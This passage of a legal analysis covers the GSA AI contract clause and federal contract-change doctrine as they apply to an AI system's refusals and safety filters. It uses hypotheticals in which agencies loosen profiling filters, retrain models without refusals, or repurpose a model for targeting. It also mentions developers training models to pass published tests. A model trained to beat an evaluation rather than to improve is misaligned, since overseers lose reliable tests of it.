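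The final clause still prevails over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service, click-through agreements and other commercial agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The March draft gave the clause this precedence by treating it as part of the schedule of supplies or services, which ranks first among the contract documents.

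However, precedence only matters where two terms conflict. The clause's notice requirement overrides terms of service that let a developer change the product without telling anyone. A usage policy that forbids profiling conflicts with a ban on discretionary refusals, but if GSA has dropped the ban, the policy probably conflicts with nothing in the clause and would still apply as part of the license. The fraud unit would then need the contractor's agreement again.

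### What the agency learns about an update

According to Will, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. It must also report changes that increase bias or degrade the performance or truthfulness of the outputs. The clause doesn't explicitly list updates that add refusals. An agency could argue that a model performs worse if it declines more of the agency's work, and the contractor could answer that the model performs as designed. The requirement is therefore more useful to an agency that wants to keep safety behavior than to one that wants less of it.

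In the March draft, the seven-day notice period started on the day the contractor identified the change. Suppose the developer loosens a filter on June 1 and discovers on June 20 that the system now compiles profiles it used to refuse. A notice on June 27, almost four weeks after the change, would have been on time. The draft also didn't specify which official should receive this notice, though it directed notices about suppliers to the ordering contracting officer. A contractor might have notified the head of the fraud unit, who would have welcomed the change and might not have passed the notice on.

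The draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI provider or materially changing an existing one, so GSA evidently considered advance notice workable for those changes. A weakened refusal is often a side effect of training for some other purpose, and the developer may discover it only after release, which is a reason to accept late notice for guardrails. That reason doesn't apply when a developer loosens a filter on purpose.

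The March draft required contractors to make a reasonable effort to let the government use a successor model alongside the current one before replacing it, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 days for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the final clause still combines notice with access to successor models and tests run by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy this structure. While both models are running, an agency can send them the same requests and compare what each refuses.

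The March version of this right had large gaps. It required only reasonable effort, and the developer decides which versions to call major or minor. It also applied only when a model was replaced, so changing a filter or system instruction would not start a trial period, even though refusals can change fastest in those layers.

The government's own tests can cover that gap. The final clause lets it run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Under the March draft, these would test the system as deployed for government users, including its filters, and the contractor would supply the tools to automate them. An agency concerned about profiling could write a few hundred requests that the system should refuse and run them every night. It would then learn of a weakened filter the next morning, well before any notice arrived. However, a small benefits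 agency may not have the staff to write and maintain those requests.

Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* noted that the June draft let the government test without warning and without disclosing its benchmarks in advance. A contractor can't easily design a system to pass a test whose subject it doesn't know. But the government has a good reason for secrecy, because developers could train a model to pass a published test without otherwise improving it. Disclosing the topics but not the questions would largely address both concerns.

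### Whether the government can stop a change

Notice after a change gives the government no power to stop it, and trial access does not give an agency the right to approve the successor model. An agency that dislikes the successor can complain during the 30 days, but the developer can still retire the old model as soon as they end. To make the contractor restore an earlier refusal, the agency needs a contract term that promises the refusal, such as a requirement in the schedule of supplies or services. The test results would then be good evidence of a breach.

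Under the final clause, the government may suspend use of the system "at any time". The June draft allowed it to suspend use until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed performance issues, but the final version drops that condition. The older GSA rule forbids the vendor to suspend service on its own initiative, so the vendor must keep providing the system during a dispute over a refusal.

Suspension protects an agency worried about weakened guardrails against further harm. But the investigators also lose the tool for everything else they use it for, and a fixed subscription fee may continue unless the contract provides otherwise. An agency that relies on one model for its daily work will hesitate to use this right over a single refusal.

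The right to suspend may matter more as a means of persuasion. Suppose the fraud unit's contracting officer can't order the contractor to remove the refusals. The officer could suspend use, tell the contractor that the refusals are the problem, and wait. Without an order, the contractor has no obligation to change anything, but it may well give in if the account is large. If it does, the two sides should record the change in a bilateral modification, because otherwise nobody can later say what the system was supposed to refuse.

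Some critics of the drafts worried about pressure of this kind, though mostly over political content. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the final clause a significant improvement but thought it still left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also an advocacy group, did not object to testing for bias. She objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because people will interpret it differently, and she feared that the government could use it to reject a vendor whose output it disliked.

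Jessica Tillipman was relieved that the "unbiased AI principles" were mostly gone. An executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow those principles, which limits how far GSA can retreat, but she took the changes as a sign of how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually". GSA's spokesperson responded to the reactions in general terms, calling the process "highly collaborative" and saying the revisions were meant to reduce duplicate burdens, clarify obligations and make the clause more workable commercially. The spokesperson didn't explain why the limit on suspension disappeared between June and September. GSA may have wanted to avoid arguments about whether a performance issue existed, which would be sensible for a security incident but less so for a dispute over refusals.

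### When the developer is outside the clause

The March draft made the contractor responsible for the compliance of any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if that company had no contract with the government. A reseller would have been responsible for the refusals of a model it couldn't change. It could have tried to negotiate matching terms with the developer, but a small reseller has little leverage over a large AI company.

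The final clause is less demanding for resellers. The prime contractor is still responsible for implementing it, but need only use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, Will reported. GSA also changed which companies the contractor must bind. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, had argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopts this principle. According to Wiley, it defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract.

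This is reasonable for a clause about safeguarding data, but it suits model updates less well. If the developer hosts the model, it handles the agency's prompts, so the contractor has to pass the clause on to the developer, including the duty to report weakened guardrails. If the model runs in a government cloud or on the agency's own machines, the developer may never handle government data. It then appears to fall outside the definition, although it still trains every new version and decides what each one refuses. The contractor must still notify the government, but depends on the developer's release notes or its own testing to find out about changes.

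The clause partly makes up for this by requiring the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed. An agency that runs the model itself could use these to adjust filters and system instructions with less help from the developer.

It could go further by choosing an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, and retraining it to refuse more or less. GSA's rules on foreign AI affect that choice. The March draft prohibited AI components that non-US entities had manufactured, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, called this overly broad because even American AI companies rely on developers, data and open-source components from abroad. GSA partly addressed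 this objection in the final clause. Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down for open-source components or for fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published, which include many of the models an agency might realistically want to retrain.

### Adding the clause to contracts already signed

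GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from the published regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, Government Executive, 2026) gave the effective date as October 19, 2026, and contracting officers could use the clause in new contracts before then. The clause remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or replaces it through rulemaking, which will include another public comment period.

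For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to ask for the clause. Koses' memo, like the FAR, requires "appropriate consideration" when an officer adds a new rule to an existing contract. Under a commercial contract, the contractor must also agree in writing, so it can refuse the clause.

GSA changes Schedule contracts by revising the standing solicitation, an update called a refresh, and then sending every contractor a mass modification to accept that makes the same changes to its contract. Wiley reported that GSA had scheduled Refresh 34, which contains the AI clause, for November 6, 2026. Contractors had 90 days to accept the Refresh 30 changes, according to JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover*. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) expected a 60-day window for the AI clause, which would close on January 5, 2027, if counted from November 6.

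A mass modification is formally bilateral because each contractor has to accept it, but in practice contractors have little room to negotiate. Winvale, a consultancy that advises Schedule contractors, tells them that they are all required to accept mass modifications. GSA puts it more mildly, explaining that if a vendor hasn't accepted one modification before the next arrives, the new one includes the changes from both. A contractor can therefore delay the decision for a while, but later modifications will include the clause again, and GSA can decline to extend the contract when its current term ends.

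A court would probably treat an accepted mass modification as binding, even if the contractor accepted only because it would otherwise lose its federal business. The contractor could try to argue duress, but American courts generally reject that argument when the other side threatened only to do something it had a legal right to do, and GSA has no duty to keep a vendor on its Schedule forever. The contractor might do better to question what it received in return, since the memo calls for consideration. GSA could answer that continued access to agencies across the government is very valuable, although the contractor would reply that it already had that access for the rest of its term.

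GSA still has nearly unilateral power over the terms, at least over companies that can't afford to leave the Schedule. A reseller that earns most of its revenue through the Schedule will accept them. A large AI developer has more choice, because it can sell to agencies by other routes or withdraw a product from the Schedule, and agencies that depend on the product would complain.

Most of the bargaining took place before contractors received a modification to accept. The March draft drew enough opposition to delay the clause by half a year. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported that, by July, contractors told Nextgov the revision was better but needed more work. The June draft attracted more than 75 comments. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*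 (Will, 2026) reported that other companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, also had serious objections. The companies didn't get everything they asked for, but GSA had apparently dropped the license and the ban on refusals by the time Schedule contractors had to decide whether to accept the modification.

The companies in that process were mostly contractors and their trade associations. A benefits agency that wanted a particular refusal kept or removed could shape the clause for its own order only by negotiating with the contractor. A reseller's acceptance of the clause also doesn't bind the developer of the AI system. If the reseller clicks "accept" and the developer won't promise to report weakened guardrails, the reseller may be unable to perform a duty it has taken on.

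## Court and board decisions on informal orders

An AI system's refusals can change without a signed change order. For example, the head of an agency's fraud unit might email the contractor to complain about the refusals, and an engineer who wants to keep the customer happy might remove them. If the work is expensive, the contractor will want the agency to pay for it. Sometimes the agency must, because the law treats the work as a constructive change, which is extra work that the government caused without a formal change order. The contractor then gets an equitable adjustment, as if the contracting officer had ordered the work.

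The leading decisions are about a prison, a road, a dental research building and desktop computers, so they apply to AI systems only by analogy. But they mostly depend on what the contract required and who gave the instruction, and those questions are much the same for a language model.

### What the contractor has to prove

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit hears appeals in most federal contract disputes. Its decision in *Bell/Heery v. United States* (2014) requires a contractor to show that it did work beyond the contract's requirements and that the government ordered this work, expressly or impliedly. The court's decision in *Intl Data Products v. US* (2007) also accepts government fault in place of an order. A contractor therefore can't recover the cost of extra work it does on its own initiative.

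International Data Products sold computers to the Air Force under a program for favored small businesses. In 1998 a company outside the program bought it, so the Air Force had to terminate the contract. The Air Force kept demanding warranty repairs and software upgrades, and threatened to bar the company from government work if it refused. The company complied until April 2000, then stopped and sued for its costs. It lost because the price of the computers already included the repairs and upgrades. The court cited *Ets-Hokin Corp. v. United States*, a 1970 decision, for the principle that an equitable adjustment makes a contractor whole when the government modifies a contract, but the government had not modified this one.

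The same reasoning would apply to an AI contract that promises two years of updates and a working filter against profiling. If a new version of the model breaks the filter, the contractor has to repair it at its own expense, even if the agency's request is rude.

Lawyers usually recognize five kinds of constructive change: informal orders, disputed interpretations, defective specifications, failure to cooperate and forced acceleration. The simplest is the informal order, as when a contracting officer tells the contractor by phone to make the AI system refuse a type of request but never issues a signed modification.

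In a disputed interpretation, the agency insists that the contract already requires the work, the contractor does it under protest, and a court later agrees with the contractor. The Federal Circuit's *Kiewit Infrastructure West Co. v. United States* (2020) is an example. Kiewit was rebuilding about 12 miles of road in an Alaskan forest. The contract listed sites where it could dump waste and stated that "no further analysis of the environmental impacts" of using them was necessary unless Kiewit wanted to expand them. Kiewit then found about 19 acres of wetlands at the sites and had to pay for the damage to them. The government argued that the sentence referred only to the environmental statute mentioned just before it, not to the separate statute that protects wetlands. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court reversed because the sentence had no such limit and the government could have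 written one. It sent the case back to determine how much of the $490,387 at issue Kiewit should get.

Specifications are defective when the contractor follows them and the product doesn't work. Suppose the benefits agency gives the contractor a list of words the filter must block, and the list includes "disability", so the system can't summarize half the case files. *Chaney and James Construction Company v. United States* (Court of Claims, 1970) called it well established that the government warrants its own plans and specifications, and that a contractor can recover the cost of delays caused by mistakes in them. If the agency had only asked for a filter that protects health data, and the contractor had chosen the words, the contractor would have to pay for the mistakes in the list.

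The government can be at fault for a contractor's added costs even if it was not negligent. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Estimates Support Constructive Change Without Proof of Government Negligence* (2013) describes a Treasury Department maintenance contract. The agency had recommended that bidders base their fixed prices on historical data, but service calls took longer than the data showed. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes with civilian agencies, awarded the contractor its added costs without requiring proof of negligence. An agency takes a similar risk if it gives AI bidders a sample of its staff's requests so that they can estimate how many will need human review.

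An agency fails to cooperate if, for example, it withholds test accounts or sample files it promised. Contractors often argue that such failures breach the government's implied duty of good faith. Hinckley Allen's *Federal Circuit Provides Guidance on Differing Site Conditions Claims* calls *Metcalf*, a 2014 decision, a "major triumph" for contractors because it reversed a ruling that would have made such breaches extremely hard to prove.

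*Bell/Heery*, from the same year, shows how far that duty goes. The contractor was building a federal prison in New Hampshire for $238 million and planned to level the site in one step. The state's environmental regulator allowed it to disturb only 40 acres at a time, then imposed at least ten more restrictions. The contractor wrote to the contracting officer several times and got no written reply, though two officials told it that it would be treated fairly. It later asked for $7.7 million. The court dismissed the claim because the contract made the contractor responsible for permits, and because the state, not the federal government, had forced the extra work. Judge Mayer dissented because he thought the contract could plausibly be read to require federal officials to meet with the regulator, and that the contractor deserved a chance to present evidence.

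An AI contractor could face the same problem if a state passed a law requiring chatbots to refuse certain requests. If its contract made it responsible for complying with state law, the contractor would probably have to pay for the work of adding those refusals.

Forced acceleration happens when a contractor has a good excuse for being late and the government holds it to the original date anyway. For example, an agency might deliver its test requests a month late but still insist on the planned launch date, so the contractor has to pay engineers overtime.

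### Instructions from the wrong official

A contractor can do clearly extra work at a government employee's clear request and still lose its case because the employee had no actual authority. The harshest example is the Federal Circuit's 2007 decision in *Navy v. Cath-dr/Balti*.

In 1998 the Navy hired a joint venture to renovate the outside of a historic dental research building in Illinois. The contract required the contracting officer to attend a meeting before work began, but the officer didn't come. Navy staff used slides to tell the contractor to send its questions to the project manager's office and to do no extra work without written notice from that office. The contractor followed these instructions throughout the job. The project manager answered its questions in writing and marked some of the answers as contract requirements.

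*CATH-dr/Balti Joint Venture* concerned a contractor's request for $887,140 on a $3.9 million Navy contract. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA), which hears disputes over defense contracts, decided the case. Before the board, the Navy argued for the first time that the contracting officer had never ordered the work. The board found that the project manager had authority to resolve minor problems, and it upheld 13 of the contractor's 37 claims at least in part. The Navy then appealed nine of those awards.

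The Federal Circuit reversed five of the nine. Several clauses reserved changes to the contracting officer, and one required the contractor to check with that officer before following anyone else's instructions. The slides couldn't override the contract. The judges conceded that the Navy was "not without blame" and that implied authority was "a much closer case" than express authority.

An employee has implied authority when a power is an integral part of their assigned duties, even if nobody wrote it down. An official whose job is to configure an AI system might have implied authority to choose among settings that the contract leaves to the agency, but that choice doesn't change the contract. If the official wants something the contract doesn't provide, and the contract allows only the contracting officer to change it, *Cath-dr/Balti* suggests that the contractor can't rely on the official's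 duties to establish implied authority.

The contractor may still be able to rely on ratification, in which someone with authority learns the material facts and approves the unauthorized act. In the Navy case, a contracting officer wrote a 15-page decision finding the contractor entitled to payment on 12 claims, but a later two-page decision denied them all. The court sent three claims back to the board to decide whether the first decision was a ratification. Judge Prost, dissenting on this point, saw the first decision as an attempt to settle. The majority's view seems better to me on the facts described, since the officer had examined each claim in detail. Still, a contractor shouldn't have to litigate for years to learn whether a decision like this counts as ratification.

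The ASBCA was equally strict in *Circle, LLC*, which involved a $1.65 million claim about a canal in Louisiana. SmallGovCon's *Government's Engineers Couldn't Modify Contract, Says ASBCA* explains that Army engineers allegedly told the contractor at a meeting which design program to use. The program called for larger steel piles than the contractor had proposed, and these cost more because steel piles are priced by weight. The contractor lost because the engineers had no authority to change the contract.

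These results are hard on contractors that cooperate in good faith, but the rule keeps agencies from having to pay for every suggestion their staff make. A contractor can usually protect itself with one email to the contracting officer.

### Telling the contracting officer

That email also matters because of a ruling reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Court of Federal Claims Provides Guidance on Cardinal and Constructive Change* (2018). The court required the contractor to prove that the official had authority and that the contractor had given written notice that it regarded the instruction as a change order.

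The notice requirement resembles the one in the changes clause for construction, FAR 52.243-4. That clause treats an instruction or interpretation from the contracting officer as a change order if the contractor sends written notice of the order's date, circumstances and source. The contractor generally can't recover costs incurred more than 20 days before the notice, except where the government's specifications were defective.

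The fixed-price clause that an AI services contract would normally contain has no paragraph on informal orders and no 20-day limit. But under the Department of Energy's copy of Part 43, contractors must still give written notice "as soon as possible" when they believe the government has made an unsigned change. The government can then confirm the change, cancel the instruction or deny that anything has changed.

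Agencies can add a stricter clause, FAR 52.243-7, which is meant mainly for major weapon systems and is generally not used in contracts under $1 million. The parties set how many days the contractor has to give notice and how many the government has to reply. The contracting officer can also designate a technical official in writing, and the contractor must follow that official's instructions while the officer reviews them. Such a designation would suit an AI contract, because someone who understands filters could give instructions without leaving the contractor to guess whether to follow them.

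A contractor shouldn't treat silence as approval. In *Bell/Heery*, the contracting officer's failure to answer several letters did not ratify anything. If the fraud unit wants a filter removed and the contracting officer doesn't reply, the safest course is to keep the filter in place.

### Four disputes about refusals

Suppose that the developer holds a fixed-price services contract with the benefits agency directly, and that the contract reserves changes to the contracting officer.

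During a video call, a program manager asks the developer's engineer to loosen the profiling filter. The engineer changes a threshold, and the company then spends three weeks checking whether the system now answers other harmful requests. The developer would probably lose a claim for payment for that work. *Circle* is the closest analogy, because one side's technical staff gave an instruction at a meeting and the other side's followed it. The developer could win if the contracting officer knew what had happened and approved it. If the specification required the filter, the developer also departed from its contract by loosening it.

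A second dispute starts with a failed acceptance test. An agency tester sends the system 500 lawful requests and rejects it because it refuses 60 of them. If the contract requires the system to answer 95% of such requests, the rejection is correct and the developer must fix the system without extra pay, as in *Intl Data Products*. If the contract has no such standard, the tester is demanding a better product than the agency bought.

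A developer shouldn't start retraining an AI system just because a government tester says to. Jackson Kelly's *Contractors Beware* describes a 2012 board decision, *ECC International*, in which a contractor complained that government representatives had applied the wrong standard of performance and had demanded a full-time safety manager. The board denied the claims because those representatives lacked authority. A tester may have authority to reject work that fails the contract's standard, but not to raise that standard. If the contracting officer adopts the rejection in writing, the dispute becomes about how to interpret the contract, and the developer would probably win.

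The agency's contracting officer might also demand new refusals under a vague requirement. Suppose the contract calls for a "safe and reliable" system, and after a news story about benefits fraud, the officer writes that a safe system must refuse to rank named claimants by how likely they are to be cheating. The officer has the necessary authority, so the result depends on what "safe" means.

*Kiewit* is the best analogy, but it helps both sides. The court enforced broad wording as written, which helps the agency because "safe" is a very broad word. But the court also looked at the documents that bidders had received, which supported the contractor's reading. If the agency's solicitation and the developer's safety documentation listed the refusals to expect but did not include refusing to rank claimants, the developer has a good argument that it priced a system without that refusal. The agency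 would answer that the developer should have asked about such an obviously vague term before bidding. The developer would probably recover the cost of adding this refusal, but not the cost of correcting behavior that any reasonable buyer would consider unsafe.

In the last dispute, the developer releases an update and the model starts refusing to summarize case files that mention medical conditions. No official ordered or caused this, so there is no constructive change. The agency has to show that the updated system no longer conforms to the contract. If the contract requires summaries of all case files, the developer must restore them at its own expense, and *Intl Data Products* supports the agency because the price already includes that work. If the contract doesn't require them and the contracting officer still orders the developer to restore the old behavior, that order could be a constructive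 change.

### Pricing a claim and pursuing it

To meet the demand that the system refuse to rank claimants, the developer spends four weeks building the refusal and six weeks testing it. It had planned to launch the system in a second office at the start of week five but now has to wait until week 11. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 480 hours at $150 | $72,000 |
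| Re-evaluation | 400 reviewer hours at $90, plus $14,000 of computing | $50,000 |
| Delay | Support team for the second office, idle for six weeks at $9,000 a week | $54,000 |
| Overhead | 15% of $176,000 | $26,400 |
| Profit | 8% of $202,400 | $16,192 |
| Total | | $218,592 |

The agency will probably dispute the delay costs first, arguing that the support team could have worked for other customers. It may also object to the engineering costs if the developer releases the new refusal behavior to all its customers, because the agency would then be paying to improve a commercial product.

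Good records help with both objections. According to Part 43, contractors' accounting systems seldom separate the cost of changed work from other costs. An optional clause lets the contracting officer require separate accounts for changes the officer expects to cost more than $100,000. An AI developer would benefit from keeping separate accounts even when the officer doesn't require them, since its engineers may work on several customers' filters in the same week.

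Late notice could also reduce the claim. If the agency had copied the construction clause's 20-day limit into this contract and the developer gave notice on day 42, the developer could not recover the cost of the first three weeks of engineering. That cost was $54,000, or $67,068 with overhead and profit, so the claim would fall to $151,524.

The developer should therefore write to the contracting officer as soon as the demand arrives, say that it regards the demand as a change, and ask for written confirmation. It can then request an equitable adjustment and try to negotiate. If that fails, it can file a formal claim under the Contract Disputes Act.

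*Kiewit* explains that a claim needs no particular form or wording, but must clearly state its basis and amount. The Act has long required a contractor to certify any claim above $100,000, and the developer's claim is well above that figure. An authorized company representative must state that the claim is made in good faith, that the supporting data are accurate and complete to the best of that person's knowledge, and that the amount is what the contractor believes the government owes. The Act gives contractors six years from when a claim arises to submit it, but the contract's notice periods are much shorter.

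For a claim of this size, the contracting officer has 60 days to decide or to set a date for the decision. If the officer misses the deadline, the contractor can treat the claim as denied and appeal. After a written denial, the contractor has 90 days to appeal to a board or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. For a benefits agency, the board would be the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals. The losing party can appeal either decision to the Federal Circuit. These deadlines have not changed for many years, but a contractor should check the current statute because a late appeal can end the case.

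A developer that supplies its model through a reseller normally can't bring the claim itself. The reseller has to bring it on the developer's behalf, and may be reluctant to take legal action against its own customer.

The process can take years. The contractor in *Cath-dr/Balti* waited five months for an answer to its first request and filed a certified claim in December 2000. The Federal Circuit ruled in August 2007 and sent part of the case back to the board. An AI developer with $218,592 at stake could easily spend that much on lawyers, and the agency may have replaced the model several times by then. Both sides therefore have good reason to settle.

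### Whether commercial contractors can use the doctrine

Most agencies buy AI under commercial contracts, which allow changes only by written agreement of both parties. It is unclear whether a contracting officer who cannot formally order a change can still make one constructively.

The government's best argument is that the constructive change doctrine corrects a missing formality. When a contracting officer who could have signed a change order gives the instruction informally, the law treats the order as if it had been signed. Under a commercial contract, the officer's signature alone would not have changed the work, because the contractor was free to refuse, so a contractor that did the work anyway looks like a volunteer.

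The contractor can reply that the officer's demand caused the extra work, regardless of the changes clause's wording. *Kiewit* quotes an earlier decision that a contracting officer may constructively change a contract "even absent a formal order under the Changes clause". But the contracts in *Kiewit*, *Bell/Heery* and *Cath-dr/Balti* all contained the construction changes clause, so none of these decisions settles the question for a contract without that clause.

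The contractor may not need the doctrine. If the contracting officer insists on a wrong reading of "safe and reliable" and the contractor complies under protest, it can claim that the government breached the contract by demanding more than it bought. The Contract Disputes Act covers that claim too. The contractor's position is reasonably strong because the commercial clause generally requires it to keep working during a dispute.

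The developer's position is much weaker after a friendly request. If the contracting officer asks whether the developer could remove a refusal, and the developer does so without mentioning money, a court could easily conclude that it made the change for free. The developer could avoid this by replying with a price and waiting for the officer to accept in writing, which would also satisfy the written-agreement rule.

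## Court decisions on how far an ordered change may go

Even where a changes clause lets the contracting officer act alone, the order has to stay within the general scope of the contract. An order that goes further is a cardinal change, and the government breaches the contract by issuing it. An agency that enlarges the work too much also has to let other companies compete for it. Courts developed these limits in disputes over smoke generators, aircraft hangars and telephone lines, and no court appears to have applied them to an AI system's refusals yet.

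### When a change becomes a breach

In the best-known case, the Army ordered more than 1,100 smoke generators from Air-A-Plane for about $607,000. The drawings were extremely detailed, so the company priced the job assuming that little would change. The Army then made about 1,000 changes, by the company's count. In the first one alone, the Army deleted 41 drawings and told the company to hold off on buying the parts shown in another 126. The Army allowed about $85,000 extra, and the company sued for more.

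In *Air-a-Plane Corporation v. United States* (1969), the Court of Claims asked whether the changed job was "essentially the same work as the parties bargained for". It said the answer depends on the size and kind of the changes and their combined effect on the project, and that the number of changes doesn't settle it. The court ordered a trial on, among other things, how the changes had affected the unchanged parts and how much engineering and research the company had had to do. The parties settled for $90,000 that November, before the trial produced an answer, according to the court's final order in the case.

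Two years later the same court considered a Navy hangar in Massachusetts. Its frame was to have 12 concrete arches, each weighing over 100 tons, but the structure collapsed while the contractor was putting up the fourth, killing two men. The Navy told the contractor to rebuild it. The contractor blamed the collapse on the specifications, which it said didn't explain that steel tie rods had to go in first, and put its extra costs at $3.7 million on a contract of about $2 million. In *Edward R. Marden Corporation v. the United States* (1971), the Court of Claims held that these allegations, if true, described a cardinal change, even though the second hangar was presumably identical to the one first ordered. The court based this on the contractor's "entire undertaking" rather than on the product alone. This approach is useful for AI because a model can seem the same to its users while the work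 behind it changes completely.

The government can also make a cardinal change without rewriting any specification. In *Allied Materials & Equip. Co. v. United States* (Court of Claims, 1978), the Army had promised a supplier the use of certain tooling and then sold the tooling to a competitor. The court thought this might be a cardinal change and sent the case back for trial. It defined a cardinal change as an alteration so drastic that the contractor must perform "duties materially different from those originally bargained for".

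None of these contractors had proved a cardinal change when the court ruled. In *Marden*, the court assumed the contractor's allegations were true, and the other two cases needed more evidence. The contractors also had a procedural reason to allege a cardinal change, because before the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, an agency board decided the facts of an ordinary adjustment, while a breach claim, such as one for cardinal change, got a full trial in court. Some contractors have won, as in the 1966 *Luria Bros.* case that *Marden* relied on, where wrong soil information forced a contractor to dig a hangar's footings five to ten feet deeper. But such claims "are rarely successful", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Increased Security Risks May Be a Cardinal Change*.

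### When competitors should have had a chance to bid

A contractor that wants the extra work won't object, but its competitors might. The Competition in Contracting Act requires agencies to use open competition, and an agency could easily evade that requirement by awarding a modest contract and then enlarging it. The contractor's consent doesn't solve this problem, so the limit on changes applies to bilateral modifications too.

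The main decision is the Federal Circuit's *AT & T Communications, Inc. v. Wiltel, Inc.* (1993). AT&T and Sprint had won ten-year contracts to supply telecommunications to the entire federal government. In 1992 the General Services Administration and AT&T agreed to add a new kind of data line, 28 times faster than the fastest already in the contract, at a cost of about $100 million. Two competitors protested and won before a contract board, but the Federal Circuit reversed.

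The court distinguished this question from cardinal change, though it said the two overlap. A cardinal change exceeds what the changes clause allows. The question here was whether the modified contract differed materially from the one the companies had competed for, which depends largely on what bidders should have expected. The solicitation had asked for "a comprehensive set of telecommunications services" and had encouraged the winners to propose improvements as technology advanced, so bidders had good reason to expect faster lines. The court also compared the new lines with the whole contract, worth an estimated $5 billion to $8 billion, and not just with the older lines.

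In 1997 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from disappointed bidders, ruled against another modification to that contract. Nextgov's *MCI wins protest against AT&T* (1997) reported that GAO found it outside the contract's scope for AT&T to take over responsibility for NASA's networks. The contract could be changed to provide a faster version of the same service, but not to add management of a customer's network, which was a different service. GAO still compares the type of work, the length of the contract and the cost before and after the modification, according to the excerpts in Wifcon's *FAR 6.001*.

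### Four orders, from one filter to targeting

Suppose the benefits agency has a $2 million fixed-price services contract for a hosted, general-purpose model that sorts and summarizes case files. The developer holds the contract directly. The table applies both tests to four orders, with invented costs. For the last order, suppose a military personnel office has the same contract.

| Order | Cost | Cardinal change? | New competition? |
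|---|---|---|---|
| Unblock requests for profiles | $30,000 | No | No |
| Remove all filters | $150,000 | Probably not | Only if the filters affected who bid, or at what price |
| Retrain the model without refusals | $3 million | Probably | Probably |
| Move the model from office work to targeting | Depends on the integration work | Almost certainly | Yes, unless the original competition covered combat uses |

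The first order is clearly within the contract's scope. The developer still runs the same model for the same people, and no competitor would have bid differently because of one filter category.

Removing all the filters is a harder case to decide than the cost suggests. The agency can argue that the model still sorts and summarizes files, so the work is essentially the same. The developer can reply, citing *Marden*, that its undertaking has changed because it must now run a service on its own servers without protection against misuse. The agency probably wins, since courts have mostly looked at work and cost. But the developer has a stronger argument if it must build a separate system to keep the unfiltered model away from other customers. An agency can't avoid the issue by unblocking one category a month for a year, because courts consider the cumulative effect of changes.

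If a solicitation required strict filters and the agency drops that requirement after award, a rival that did not bid because it had no such filters has a reasonable basis for a protest.

Retraining probably goes beyond what the agency may order. The developer sold access to a finished model and would now have to do research with an uncertain result, much as Air-A-Plane had to do development work under a production contract. The extra cost is also 150% of the original price, roughly the same order of magnitude as in *Marden*. And the agency would probably have attracted different bidders if it had asked for retraining, because the companies that resell models are not the same as those that can retrain them.

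If the agency had originally ordered a custom fine-tune, another round of training would more likely be within scope, because training would be the work the parties bargained for. A clause inviting improvements as technology advances, like the one in *Wiltel*, would help bring new model versions within scope. It would help less with an order to remove refusals, which bidders might not consider an improvement.

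Targeting is different because the software might hardly change. A model that summarizes personnel files could summarize surveillance reports the next day. But the type of work, the consequences of an error, the testing the developer would want to do and the liability it might face would all be new. A case about security in Afghanistan offers some support for considering danger when deciding whether a change goes too far. The contractor, Planate, had six people embedded with an Air Force squadron under a fixed-price contract, and argued that a higher security risk was itself a cardinal change. Morrison Foerster pointed out that the court had decided only that it could hear the argument.

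The result could be the opposite if the original solicitation had asked for AI "for all defense missions", because bidders would then have expected military uses, and a broad competition leaves room for broader changes. If the license already allows targeting, the office may be able to start using the model for it without ordering a change.

For a standard model, the government could probably order a developer to remove filters but not to retrain the model. The wording of the solicitation, the relative cost and the amount of new research could each shift that limit. A dangerous change can still count as a small one. An order to let a model give instructions for making nerve agents could be a small change under both tests if an engineer can carry it out in ten minutes. Courts could give danger more weight, since they consider the quality of a change as well as its size, but a developer can't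 count on that.

### Working first and arguing later

A developer that thinks an order goes too far has to decide quickly whether to obey it. The standard disputes clause in commercial and other contracts requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" and comply with the contracting officer's decisions until the dispute is resolved, according to Mondaq's *Contract Spotlight The Duty to Perform During Disputes*. Boards generally treat a refusal as abandonment or repudiation of the contract, according to *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance* by the law firm Cohen Seglias.

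A cardinal change can release the contractor from having to keep working during a dispute, depending on the wording of the contract's disputes clause. The standard clause requires work to continue during disputes over claims "arising under" the contract, which are claims that some contract clause can resolve, such as a request for an equitable adjustment. No clause resolves a cardinal change, so the contractor may stop. A variant called Alternate I extends the requirement to claims "arising under or relating to" the contract, which include breaches such as a cardinal change. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *33.215 Contract clauses* prescribes Alternate I when the agency has determined that work must continue during any dispute. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 33*, defense officers use it for missiles, aircraft and related electronics, and whenever they determine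 that continued performance is vital to national security. A developer with Alternate I in its contract may therefore have to retrain the model before the dispute is resolved, even if the order is a cardinal change.

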